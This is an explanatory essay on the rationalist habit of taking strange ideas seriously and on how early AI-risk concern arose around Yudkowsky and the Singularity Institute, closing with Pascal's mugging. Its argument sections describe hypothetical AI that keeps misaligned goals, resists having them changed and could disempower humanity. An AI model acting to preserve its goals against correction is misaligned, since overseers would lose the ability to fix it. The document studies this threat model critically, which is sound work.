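# Taking strange ideas seriously: the habit behind early concern about AI risk, and its critics

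## What it means to take an idea seriously

Taking an idea seriously means working out what it implies for one's other beliefs and plans, and changing them accordingly. The phrase became a term of art in the rationalist community, the people who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study and improve human reasoning. Many of them prized following an argument to its conclusion and acting on it, even when the conclusion sounded absurd to others. Much of the earliest organised concern about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, came from this community. Admirers credit the habit with bringing these people to a neglected problem early, while critics blame it for overconfidence and, in a few groups, serious harm.

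The Singularity Institute, a non-profit older than the rationalist community, formed in 2000 around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. "Singularity" was a common early name for the intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid growth in ability once AI systems can improve AI systems. In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about cognitive biases and now the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, people commonly trace rationalist writing to that site's comments section. Yudkowsky spun off LessWrong as a separate forum in 2009, and the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For several years Yudkowsky was the central figure at the institute and the central writer on LessWrong, so people who came to the forum for the clear thinking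 also met the argument about AI.

### Newsome's web of beliefs

In an August 2010 LessWrong post titled *Taking Ideas Seriously*, Will Newsome described the habit as a technique. He pictured a person's beliefs as a connected web, something like a Bayesian network (a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims linked to it). Taking an idea seriously means changing one belief and then carrying that change, accurately and completely, through the rest of the web.

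Newsome broke taking an idea seriously into several activities. A person checks the new idea against their existing picture of the world and looks for contradictions. If they have no beliefs about the subject, they make a rough sketch of the new area and ask how it changes neighbouring ones. They work out what would follow if the idea were true and what would follow if it were false. They also notice when being right or wrong about it would greatly change the value of their choices. The ideas he suggested treating this way included cryonics and world economic collapse.

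Everyone does some of this. Luise, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others), gives the example that learning a friend has Covid should also raise one's estimate of the chance of having it oneself. Only one further belief changes in that case, whereas losing one's religion, Newsome's best example, changes many more. He sometimes wished he could have had that experience, which he imagined as terrifying and exhilarating.

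A commenter who had gone through it told him not to wish for it. The commenter had long treated inner speech as a conversation with God, gave up the belief during university, and then sat in an exam silently mouthing prayers, stopping, and starting again without noticing. The commenter argued that nobody carries a change through the whole web of beliefs at once. People keep finding old habits and conclusions that rested on the abandoned belief long afterwards, and they sometimes blame it for things it did not cause. This is a single recollection, which the commenter admitted to remembering unreliably, but it is a more believable account of the process than Newsome's tidy diagram.

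Newsome held up Yudkowsky as a model of taking ideas seriously. Newsome wrote that when Yudkowsky first read about the Singularity, he saw at once that it bore on all his other beliefs. Newsome supposed that he himself, like almost anyone else, would have thought the idea was pretty neat and then gone off to study string theory. This is an admirer's account of another man's thoughts, and it covers only what Yudkowsky believed, but his career clearly shows that he also reorganised his working life around the idea.

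A commenter asked whether the skill comes naturally or through practice. Someone, apparently Newsome, replied that every long-term member of the Singularity Institute had it and that examples outside the institute were much scarcer. The commenter pointed out that people without it would probably never have become long-term members. The institute may have collected people who already had the skill, in which case its membership is no evidence that others could learn it. Newsome, however, had been reasonably sure that readers with a decent grasp of the basics could pick it up and use it immediately.

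### Compartmentalization

The opposite of the habit is compartmentalization, which means holding a belief in one area of life without letting it affect beliefs or actions in others. Newsome mentioned statisticians who play the lottery. Suppose a statistician can show at work that a two-dollar ticket pays back less than a dollar on average, and on the way home she buys one as an investment. Her statistics contain no mistake. They just never reach the purchase. (If she buys the ticket for the fun of it, there is nothing to correct.)

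Newsome thought compartmentalization was the natural state of the mind, even for the average scientist. LessWrong's reference entry *Compartmentalization* adds that a person may reason excellently in one domain and terribly in others. Expertise therefore offers little protection. Newsome applied this to AI, complaining of researchers who fully accept that no God will step in to prevent disasters but still fail to connect what they already believe and conclude that a general AI could be very dangerous.

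That diagnosis assumes that the conclusion follows. A researcher might have considered the step from "nothing protects us" to "this machine is dangerous" and rejected it for technical reasons. From outside, that researcher looks the same as one who never considered it. Anyone who explains disagreement by compartmentalization has to show which kind of researcher they are describing, and Newsome did not try to do this.

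Five weeks after Newsome's post, Anna Salamon made a broader claim in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010). She argued that many of the techniques LessWrong taught for forming accurate beliefs are ways of reducing compartmentalization, and that people who extended them to more of the mind would also get better at achieving their aims. Her claim turned what Newsome had offered as one technique into something close to a theory of the whole forum's purpose. Salamon later moderated her conclusions in a comment.

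LessWrong's reference entry *Taking Ideas Seriously*, which has the same title as Newsome's post, says that the habit lets people act on new ideas sooner, though it may also make them vulnerable to convincing but wrong arguments if they lack the skill to evaluate them. Some of Newsome's first readers had already defended keeping ideas in separate mental compartments as a safety mechanism for that reason.

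### Entertaining, believing and acting

People can take the same idea seriously and still disagree about how probable it is. "Taking an idea seriously" can refer to three different attitudes, and much of the quarrel over early AI risk comes from confusing them.

A person can entertain an idea without believing it. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, a collection of short notes on LessWrong, Benito wanted a concise way to say that he was tracking a hypothesis. He meant that he had chosen it as one of the handful of hypotheses a finite mind can watch. This claims more than logical possibility, but it does not imply that he gave the hypothesis even a 1 to 10% probability.

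Belief is a matter of degree, and LessWrong's members usually discussed it in terms of probability. The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a new piece of evidence or argument. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. For example, a claim with a prior of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false moves the odds to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. The claim is now about nine times as probable as before, but it is still very probably false.

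The same calculation applies to arguments. If clever people can make a persuasive case for a false claim nearly as easily as for a true one, then hearing a persuasive case has a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2, and the 1% probability barely rises. So two people can agree that an argument is impressive but disagree by a factor of eight about how much it should change their minds.

The standard for acting on an idea differs from the standard for believing it. The usual standard for acting is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a homeowner learns that the wiring in houses like hers sometimes starts fires, and she puts the chance that hers will at 2%. A fire would cost her $200,000, and new wiring, which would remove the danger, costs $1,500. Her expected loss is $4,000 (2% of $200,000) if she does nothing and $1,500 if she rewires.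 She should rewire, even though she thinks it 98% likely that the old wiring would never have caused a fire.

The probability is only part of that sum. If new wiring removed just a quarter of the danger, it would save her $1,000 on average for an outlay of $1,500, and she should keep her money. In general an action of this kind is worth its cost when

*p × r × L > c*

where *p* is the probability of the bad outcome, *r* the fraction of that probability which the action removes, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost of acting.

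In a March 2012 LessWrong discussion, *Cult impressions of Less Wrong/SI*, one participant argued that a purely selfish person who puts the risk from AI at 10%, a high figure, still has no reason to devote their life to the problem. One person's work might reduce the risk only to 9.99%, and most people would not give up all their welfare for that.

The answer changes once other people count. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand, would save 700,000 lives in expectation among the roughly seven billion people alive in 2012, and an altruist could reasonably give up a career for that. But the participant picked 9.99% as an illustration, and nobody had measured how far one person's work shifts the risk. The expected number of lives saved falls to 700 if the true effect is a thousand times smaller, and it becomes negative if the work speeds up the danger. An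 altruist who acted on AI risk in those years was relying on a guess about *r* at least as much as on a belief about *p*.

Luise's definition does not quite fit such a person, because it requires agreeing with the idea first. Taking the idea seriously then means updating the whole network of beliefs and acting on the result. This describes one common failure well, in which someone accepts that animals can suffer and that veganism is therefore good, but goes on eating as before. It leaves out the homeowner, who does not agree that her house will burn down. Newsome's version includes her, since he asked what follows if the idea is true and what follows if it is false, and wrote of looking into unfriendly AI because it *might* destroy everyone he loved.

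The difference affects who deserves blame. If the old wiring turns out to have been sound, the homeowner made no mistake, and neither did a person who worked on AI risk at a stated probability of 5% if the danger proves unreal. Someone who announced near-certainty can be badly wrong. But people seldom write their probabilities down beforehand, and they can easily redescribe a failed prediction later as a prudent bet. One of Newsome's commenters warned against taking ideas seriously unless one can also take uncertainty seriously, since people naturally far overestimate both how likely a claim is and how well they have judged it. The commenter thought that ignoring strange ideas was a crude remedy for this, but better than nothing for those who need one.

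### The warning and the retraction

Newsome's original post warned that taking certain ideas seriously is not always best for one's mental health, and that it is sometimes better to recognise this and move on to other ideas. He even allowed that ignorance can be rational given a person's own aims, which is in tension with the essay's urging readers to follow every implication.

His readers disagreed about how real the danger was. One wrote that following very big and frightening ideas all the way through had driven several members of LessWrong "nuts", but declined to name them. Another was highly sceptical that any truth predictably makes people insane, and said that the fear of going mad from accepting a claim very conveniently protects whatever one already believes. This reader had once expected to be crushed by the thought that the universe contains no ultimate justice, but had come to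 accept it and was as happy as ever. These accounts are anecdotes, and nobody counted cases.

Newsome came to share the worry. He no longer endorses the post, according to a notice now above it, and he explained why in the *Cult impressions* discussion. Another member had written there that almost any idea can become the object of a "death spiral", in which enthusiasm feeds on itself, if people approach it the way Newsome wanted them to. Newsome replied that he had recanted. He called his post "sheer typical mind fallacy", the error of assuming that other minds work like one's own. Various people who had taken up the slogan understood it differently from him, and he thought it had clearly damaged some of them. A post titled *Posts I repent of* followed on 20 March 2012, and a member later directed a reader who had asked for Newsome's reasons to it.

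His explanation in the discussion is narrower than the notice suggests. He withdrew the assumption that he could teach the practice to strangers in a blog post and expect them to do what he did. He did not argue that beliefs should stay in separate compartments, or that he had been wrong about any particular idea. Whether the habit served the people who already had it remains an open question, and their record is better evidence on that than anyone's description of the technique.

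Understanding that record requires asking four questions. What was the argument? Who acted on it, rather than just finding it interesting, and how probable did they think it was? Was it checked by an outside critic, by a rule the person had adopted beforehand, or by nothing? And what happened?

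## How a small group came to treat AI as a danger, 1996 to 2013

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to build a machine smarter than any human, and to do it soon. He had been urging others to want this since he was 17. He took the idea seriously enough to commit his working life to it, and only several years later came to think that such a machine would be lethal by default.

### From welcome to warning

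Yudkowsky got the idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge held that once people create intelligences greater than their own, nobody will be able to extrapolate from history to what comes next. Yudkowsky came across this claim in a library copy of one of Vinge's books. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading Vinge, he wrote an essay, "Staring Into The Singularity". He announced it in November 1996 in a message headed *Sites*, where he also gave the essay's interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

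Yudkowsky himself therefore partly supports Newsome's story about how quickly he embraced the idea. But he acted on the conclusion that everyone should hurry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was safe to rush to build a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, because he expected it to be moral. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) describes his attempt in 1997 to argue for this properly. If moral truths exist, he reasoned, a superintelligence will be clever enough to discover them and will act on them. If none exist, nothing it does can be wrong, even destroying the world, because no outcome is better than another. Either way, people should build it. The argument wrongly assumes that a superintelligence would act on the moral truths it discovered. A machine could work out what is right and have no tendency to do it, much as a historian can understand a religion without practising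 it.

By September 1998 he was still sure that the machines would be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms if efficiency required it. He urged his readers to go ahead anyway. He wrote that all earlier generations had died, and that it might not be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He added that his dedication to the Singularity stayed about the same whether he put the probabilities of these outcomes at 0% or 90%.

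At 18, he had followed his premises to the possible death of everyone he loved, and in that message he accepted the result wholeheartedly, without compartmentalizing it. In expected-value terms, he had assigned nearly all the value to humanity's successor and very little to human survival, so the calculation gave the same answer at almost any probability of extinction.

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999, revised 2000), Yudkowsky described how to bring about the Singularity. He was already worried about human extinction, but he thought that delaying AI would cause it. He considered nanotechnology (here, machinery that builds things atom by atom) the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted AI to arrive first. Programmers would write a "seed AI", at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time.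 His target was 2010, and preferably 2005. He expected some of the public to react badly, and he told supporters to prepare to fight regulation of AI development, or to evade it if they lost. The institute was founded in July 2000.

By 2001 he had noticed that somebody would have to design the machine's goals. *Creating Friendly AI*, his long text for the institute from that year, is about how to do this, and "Friendly AI" became the group's name for a machine with benevolent goals. But he carried on. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dated the real break with his earlier thinking to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He wrote that he had not been updating his beliefs for six years.

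He gave two explanations for the delay. People in the field respected someone with code or a start-up, and he would have lost status by saying that he did not yet know how to proceed. He had also never felt that failure could really happen. He compared his former self to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but doesn't bother with a seat belt. He had constructed careful arguments for tolerating the risk, and he now saw that their quality had no effect on it. Newsome held him up as a model, but he had known for at least a year that an AI's goals were a problem and had not changed his plans.

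These dates come mostly from his memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, let alone the years. The documents from 1998 to 2000 confirm that he put speed first at the time, so the change came later, probably gradually.

Yudkowsky still wanted to build AI, but only after solving the problem of its goals. A commenter on his 2008 post, apparently Shane Legg, thought this order was risky. He argued that anyone who studied friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that the study would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. He and Yudkowsky agreed that the danger was real, but they spent the following years on nearly opposite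 plans.

### The argument and its new parts

The institute traced its case to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, begin from Good's paper. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is not the highest possible, and people will eventually build machines that exceed it.
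2. A machine that is good enough at AI research can improve itself, and the improvements may compound.
3. High intelligence does not bring humane goals with it.
4. A machine that pursues a goal will resist having the goal changed, because the change would defeat it.
5. People therefore have to get the goals right before they run such a machine, since they may not get a second attempt.

Yudkowsky supported the claim about human limits with physics. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he pointed out that signals travel along human nerve fibres at about a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation at a synapse gives off about a million times the minimum heat that physics allows. The brain's hardware is nowhere near the best possible, and he saw no reason to think its software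 was any closer. This is good evidence that faster minds can exist, but it has little bearing on how hard they are to build.

He described the compounding with a single number. Suppose an improvement of size δ lets the machine find further improvements of size *k*δ, which lead to others of size *k*²δ, and so on. After *n* rounds the total gain is

*δ(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)*

If each gain is half the previous one (*k* = 0.5), a first gain of 10 points never leads to more than 20 points in total, however many rounds follow. If each gain is 1.2 times the previous one (*k* = 1.2), the total reaches about 260 points after ten rounds and keeps growing. Yudkowsky called these outcomes a fizzle and an explosion. Nobody knew the value of *k*, or whether it would stay constant as the machine improved.

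A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses computer chess as evidence against Good's argument. Chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. Yudkowsky instead used chess as evidence that returns do not start to diminish once programs pass the human level. The two observations are compatible. If every extra hundred rating points requires multiplying resources by a fixed factor, a self-improving program has to keep multiplying its resources to keep improving at the same rate. Chess cannot show whether greater intelligence would let it do that, because a better chess program is no better at designing computers.

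Good's thesis that gains in machine intelligence would compound got little formal attention in the institute's early years. In 2013, thirteen years after the institute was founded, Yudkowsky presented his own analysis in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and wrote that there had been "very little attempt" to deal with the thesis formally.

Earlier writers had already described an intelligence explosion and suggested that it might be dangerous. Good was optimistic only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that greater-than-human intelligence was imminent, and he expected the human era to end soon after it arrived.

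The newer part of the argument was that AI would cause harm even without malice or malfunction. A machine could have any of an enormous range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them would leave people alive and well. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that when he tried to explain how small this target was, other would-be builders of AI asked how he could be so sure that they wouldn't win the lottery. He also argued that goals are stable, using the example that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not currently want people to die. By the same reasoning, a machine with the wrong goals would keep them. In 2011 Yudkowsky still could not prove this formally, because the standard mathematics of rational choice failed when he applied it to an agent that rewrites itself.

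The case for danger depends mostly on the claims about goals. Without them, an intelligence explosion could be excellent news, as Yudkowsky had thought in 1996. He reversed his position by dropping one assumption about morality, and did not need a new theory of machine intelligence to do so.

### Selecting people who accept strange ideas

Around 2000 the discussion moved to SL4, a mailing list named after the top level of Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock", the level that covers the Singularity. In *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, invited readers to find the level of technology they could face with "calm acceptance". It said they had probably chosen correctly if lower levels seemed boring and higher ones flaky, and added that it was not endorsing any particular level as correct.

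Yudkowsky later complained that almost everyone was misusing the scale to describe what fascinated people, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. On either reading, the scale does not distinguish someone who calmly examines the Singularity and concludes that it is flaky from someone who is not ready for it. A list named after the top level was likely to attract people who had already stopped finding the idea strange.

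The list's members still held different views. It was active by April 2000, when Greg A (2000), in a thread about a *Washington Post* article, suggested extending humanity's control of the universe through commercial automation while restraining its growth enough to protect people's humanity. Yudkowsky wanted more than open-minded conversation, and in his plan he had invited readers to join another list, for "Singularitarians", if they thought the Singularity a worthwhile goal and were interested in making it happen.

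Ten years later he was still puzzled that so few people responded. He wrote *That Magical Click* (2010) after a gathering of people who had signed up for cryonics, which means preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He told one woman there that the universe contains no magic. She replied that science still doesn't understand many things. He began his usual explanation, that ignorance is a fact about the person and not about the phenomenon. She understood at once and interrupted to say that in that case the concept of magic was not even consistent.

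Yudkowsky used "click" to mean following a very short chain of reasoning that most other people stray from and are hard to bring back to. Others at the gathering had told him similar stories about cryonics, and many of them had found it obvious when it was casually mentioned. The intelligence explosion was another of his examples. He thought that people who click on one such idea are more likely than average to click on another, and he called Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, a "superclicker". His best guess was that these people fail to compartmentalize.

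The definition assumes that the short chain of reasoning is sound. Someone who instantly accepts a false idea has the same experience of sudden obviousness and meets the same resistance from everyone else. Yudkowsky himself had clicked on Vinge's idea and then, in his words of 1998, "got large chunks of it wrong". It had also seemed obvious to him that intelligence would bring morality. In 2010 he wrote that anyone who clicks on an idea in childhood should review it later, and that he would be less confident if he had clicked five seconds earlier. But he did not see the disagreement of almost everyone else as a reason to doubt himself, and was content to conclude that "people are crazy, the world is mad".

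He also tried to reach people for whom the argument had not clicked. By 2011 he was saying that LessWrong came out of years of failing to get others involved, which had led him to go back and teach the basics people needed to follow the advanced argument. He said the institute had grown faster since he began doing so. The writing may have changed how its readers thought, but it also put the argument in front of many more people, some of whom would have accepted it anyway. Either effect, or both, could explain the growth he reported.

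### Those who did not change course

Good's career does not fit well with the belief that seeing an implication leads people to act on it. He had worked with Alan Turing on early computers and was an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, whose rule for weighing evidence LessWrong's members later valued. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote about such machines several more times, but he remained a statistician. In 1965 there was probably little else he could do, since no project was close to building one and he wanted it built. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Yudkowsky would reverse his own view in much the same way, but Good was in his eighties and his career was over when he changed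 his mind.

Scott Aaronson, a young computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained his refusal in detail in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He had read Overcoming Bias for two years and knew the argument well. He was replying mainly to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted the Singularity by extending exponential trends in technology. Yudkowsky also rejected that method, and wrote that the Singularity he worked on had little to do with the growth of computing power. But most of Aaronson's reasons apply to both men's views.

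The reason he considered most important came from his own field. Theorists are used to questions they can state perfectly but have no idea how to answer, so they learn to look for an easier question that they must answer first. He thought "How can we build a human-level AI?" was one of these questions. He also expected that people approaching a very distant goal would discover an unforeseen reason why it was the wrong one. He saw no harm in a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, but he thought others had less need to join them because those few were already saying what was worth saying.

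His remaining reasons were more personal. According to the "Doomsday Argument", one's own place in human history suggests that humanity may not last much longer, and this still dampened his optimism after he had read the rebuttals. He had also tried to build AI himself. At 12 he set out to write a program that would learn to converse and obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but he got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. As a student he programmed football-playing robots and learned a lot about making them pass a ball, but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was centuries or millennia away.

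Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Heavier-than-air flight, he wrote, had looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. This is a good reply, but, as Yudkowsky said, it gives no reason to think AI was near. It also doesn't address Aaronson's point about easier questions. If nobody in 2008 knew enough to do useful work on the problem, a physicist or a programmer had no reason to change jobs, even if the danger was real and close.

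Aaronson had not compartmentalized his beliefs. In a comment under *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post about their recorded conversation, he wrote that someone who truly believed that the Singularity was near, and that present actions had even a fighting chance of affecting it predictably, would be sensible to be "really, really obsessed", as Yudkowsky was. Aaronson did not believe those things. He also objected when another reader made fun of Yudkowsky's manner, since he had often seen people use a speaker's awkwardness as an excuse to ignore what was said. In 2022, when AI looked very different, Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That decision fits his earlier comment better than it fits the idea that he had failed to connect his beliefs.

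Other readers doubted that the institute was doing research at all. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* told Yudkowsky that AI researchers ignored him because his method was "vague to the point of uselessness" and he had chosen a position that nobody could ever test, not because they were too dim to follow him. The comment is rude and doesn't address the argument about goals. But its complaint about testing was fair, because in 2008 the institute had no system that an outsider could examine.

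### How much the habit explains

LessWrong's members had their own theory of why outsiders stayed away. Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) argued that communities develop blind spots that keep people from acting on their more dangerous beliefs, and that reasoning can remove the blind spots and leave the beliefs. One commenter applied this to the Singularity Institute. Most people enjoy films about a small group that saves the world and say that every life counts equally, the commenter wrote, but when some nerds took both ideas seriously and founded the institute, almost everyone else thought they were really weird.

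Another commenter called this attitude terribly counterproductive, because treating potential donors as hypocrites would only make them harder to win over. The commenter argued that lots of people, especially young people, want to save the world, but that outsiders found the institute weird because its method was unconventional, hard to market and similar to bizarre science fiction, some of whose promoters had links to the institute. The original commenter replied that people who really cared would at least have checked whether the idea had a good pedigree, and that outsiders also neglected more scientifically respectable extinction threats.

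That last point is partly persuasive, because the strangeness of AI cannot explain why people neglected the respectable threats. But it does not show that doubts about the institute were excuses. In 2009 a person could value all lives equally, accept that AI might be dangerous, and still see no evidence that the institute was reducing the danger. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, made a similar objection in 2012.

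Transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome the biological limits of human life through technology, is one of several explanations that compete with the habit. Yudkowsky grew up on its books and argued on its mailing lists. In September 1998 he joined a debate with Vinge about the Singularity on the Extropians list, a transhumanist forum (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Transhumanism explains how he met the idea and why he found people willing to discuss it, but not why he did so much more about it than most of them. Robin Hanson, who was also in that debate, later shared a blog with Yudkowsky and went on disagreeing with him about the intelligence explosion. The movement's enthusiasm also explains Yudkowsky's wish to build AI much better than it explains his decision in 2002 to stop and say "I'm not ready".

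Science fiction also only partly explains why Yudkowsky founded an institute. He got the idea from the novelist Vernor Vinge, and it looked like fiction to outsiders, but very few of Vinge's many other readers did the same.

Money mattered more than the community's own accounts suggest. Yudkowsky had predicted in his plan that a few wealthy people in Silicon Valley would provide most of the funding. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for the institute's start, and the investor Peter Thiel later became a major donor. Without them, Yudkowsky would probably have kept writing, but he could hardly have paid colleagues. It also helped that he had never attended college, so he had no degree or academic post to put at risk. Aaronson's research career was going well, so he had more to lose and could have acted differently even if he gave the argument the same weight.

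Nick Bostrom's career is the strongest evidence against the view that the rationalist community was necessary for people to take AI risk seriously. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was publishing on superintelligence in the late 1990s and wrote academic papers on extinction risks and the ethics of advanced AI in 2002 and 2003. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, a year before Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias. But he had helped found a transhumanist association and moved in the same circles as Yudkowsky, so he did not discover the idea independently. He did take it seriously in the sense used here, because he made it a large part of his life's work, in a profession that pays people to pursue odd arguments.

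The habit of taking strange ideas seriously therefore seems to explain the group's commitment to its central idea better than the idea's discovery. Yudkowsky and his colleagues took the idea from people who had not reorganised their lives around it. The habit made them persistent, and willing to lose a lot of status by changing plans once Yudkowsky saw his mistake. But it did not protect them from making the mistake, and for six years it led them to put more effort into the mistaken plan. This conclusion rests on a handful of careers, and the record mostly omits people who took some other strange idea just as seriously and got nowhere.

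### Respectability and truth

The argument gained academic standing around 2010, when the philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of the Singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal followed it with an issue of replies from contributors including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Hanson. LessWrong members listed and discussed the issue's contents in *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012). One of the site's readers said Dennett dismissed the Singularity quickly without really saying why.

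The members had mixed feelings. The issue also contained a paper by the physicist Frank Tipler on the "inevitable goodness" of the Singularity, a view that resembled the one Yudkowsky had abandoned but was more elaborate. One member called the paper terrible and wondered how it had got through peer review. Another asked whether the institute should still want to publish in philosophy journals if they accepted papers like Tipler's. A third pointed out that editors often invite the articles for special issues and review them only lightly. Publication had made the subject respectable, and with it Tipler's conclusion as well as Yudkowsky's.

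Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* took the case to a much wider audience in 2014. Machine-learning researchers did not all agree with the details. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave only a 10% probability to superintelligence arriving within two years of human-level AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

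Those signatures refute the charge that only cranks worry about AI. They are also some evidence that the danger is real, since many of the signatories know how the systems work, but they are much weaker evidence for the institute's particular argument. The statement does not mention an intelligence explosion or machines that protect their goals, and someone could sign it because they feared that terrorists would use AI to design viruses. The signatories also did not all reach their views independently, because by 2023 Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings had been circulating in the field for years.

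In his interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky listed conditions under which all of his institute's work would prove unnecessary. There might be no intelligence explosion. The methods engineers develop for controlling weaker AI systems might work fairly well on stronger ones. Or sufficiently advanced machines might inevitably be nice, as he had believed as a teenager.

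## Pascal's mugging and Roko's basilisk: two arguments the founders refused to follow

In 1998 Yudkowsky accepted the possible death of everyone alive because his premises seemed to require it. By 2007 he was willing to reject a conclusion first and look for the faulty premise afterwards. That October he published Pascal's mugging, an argument he could not refute but was unwilling to act on. In July 2010 he deleted another argument, Roko's basilisk, from LessWrong and banned the site's members from discussing it.

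### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to create and kill a vast number of people. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that any chance of eternal life in heaven is worth more than whatever a believer gives up for it. People usually answer Pascal by pointing to all the other possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Because the rewards are all infinite, they arguably cancel out. This answer doesn't apply to the mugger because he threatens a finite number of people.

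Suppose he threatens 10³⁰ people, and the passer-by puts the chance that he is telling the truth at 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. The expected number of deaths from refusing is

*10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰*

or ten billion, which is more people than were alive in 2007. Anyone who decides by expected value should pay.

The obvious reply is that 10⁻²⁰ is far too high. Formal versions of Occam's razor halve a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit of information (a single yes-or-no choice) needed to specify it. A universe with a truthful wizard in it takes many bits to specify. If it takes 100, the prior is about 10⁻³⁰ and the expected loss from refusing is about one life. If it takes 120, the expected loss is about a millionth of a life, so the passer-by can keep the five dollars.

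This works against 10³⁰ people but not against larger numbers, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 means 3 × 3 × 3, which is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. If each arrow adds ten bits to the description, the third makes the mugger's story 1,024 times less probable, but it raises the number of victims from trillions to a number too long to write out with all the atoms in the universe. Yudkowsky's mugger used four arrows. Yudkowsky wrote that multiplying the mugger's number by a fraction that begins with as many zeros as the Bible has letters gives practically the same number.

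The problem does not need a mugger. The expected value of any action is the sum, over every hypothesis, of

*2⁻ᵏ × V*

where *k* is the length of the hypothesis in bits and *V* is what the action would be worth if the hypothesis were true. When *V* can grow faster than 2ᵏ, the terms get larger instead of smaller and the sum never settles on a value. Someone who applied both rules strictly could not work out whether to buy lunch.

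Yudkowsky worried about this mainly because of AI. A person would dismiss the mugger, but a machine built to follow the two rules would have no reason to, and everything it did would depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities. He considered assigning lower probability to hypotheses that need a lot of computation, as well as to those that need a long description. But that rule would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computation than real galaxies.

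He had no solution, but he still would not pay: "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars". He had discussed a version of the problem with three colleagues in 2006, and he ended the post by inviting philosophers to try to solve it.

One commenter asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. With numbers this large, even a minute tendency to do so gives paying the higher expected value. A third pointed out that anyone who pays can be controlled by whoever makes up the biggest number. That is a good reason to refuse muggers, but it doesn't cover long shots in which nobody is making a threat. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000. Giving it to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria will certainly save one life,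 while giving it to some very speculative physics research has perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of leading to infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The physics still has the higher expected value, even though nobody is trying to exploit the donor.

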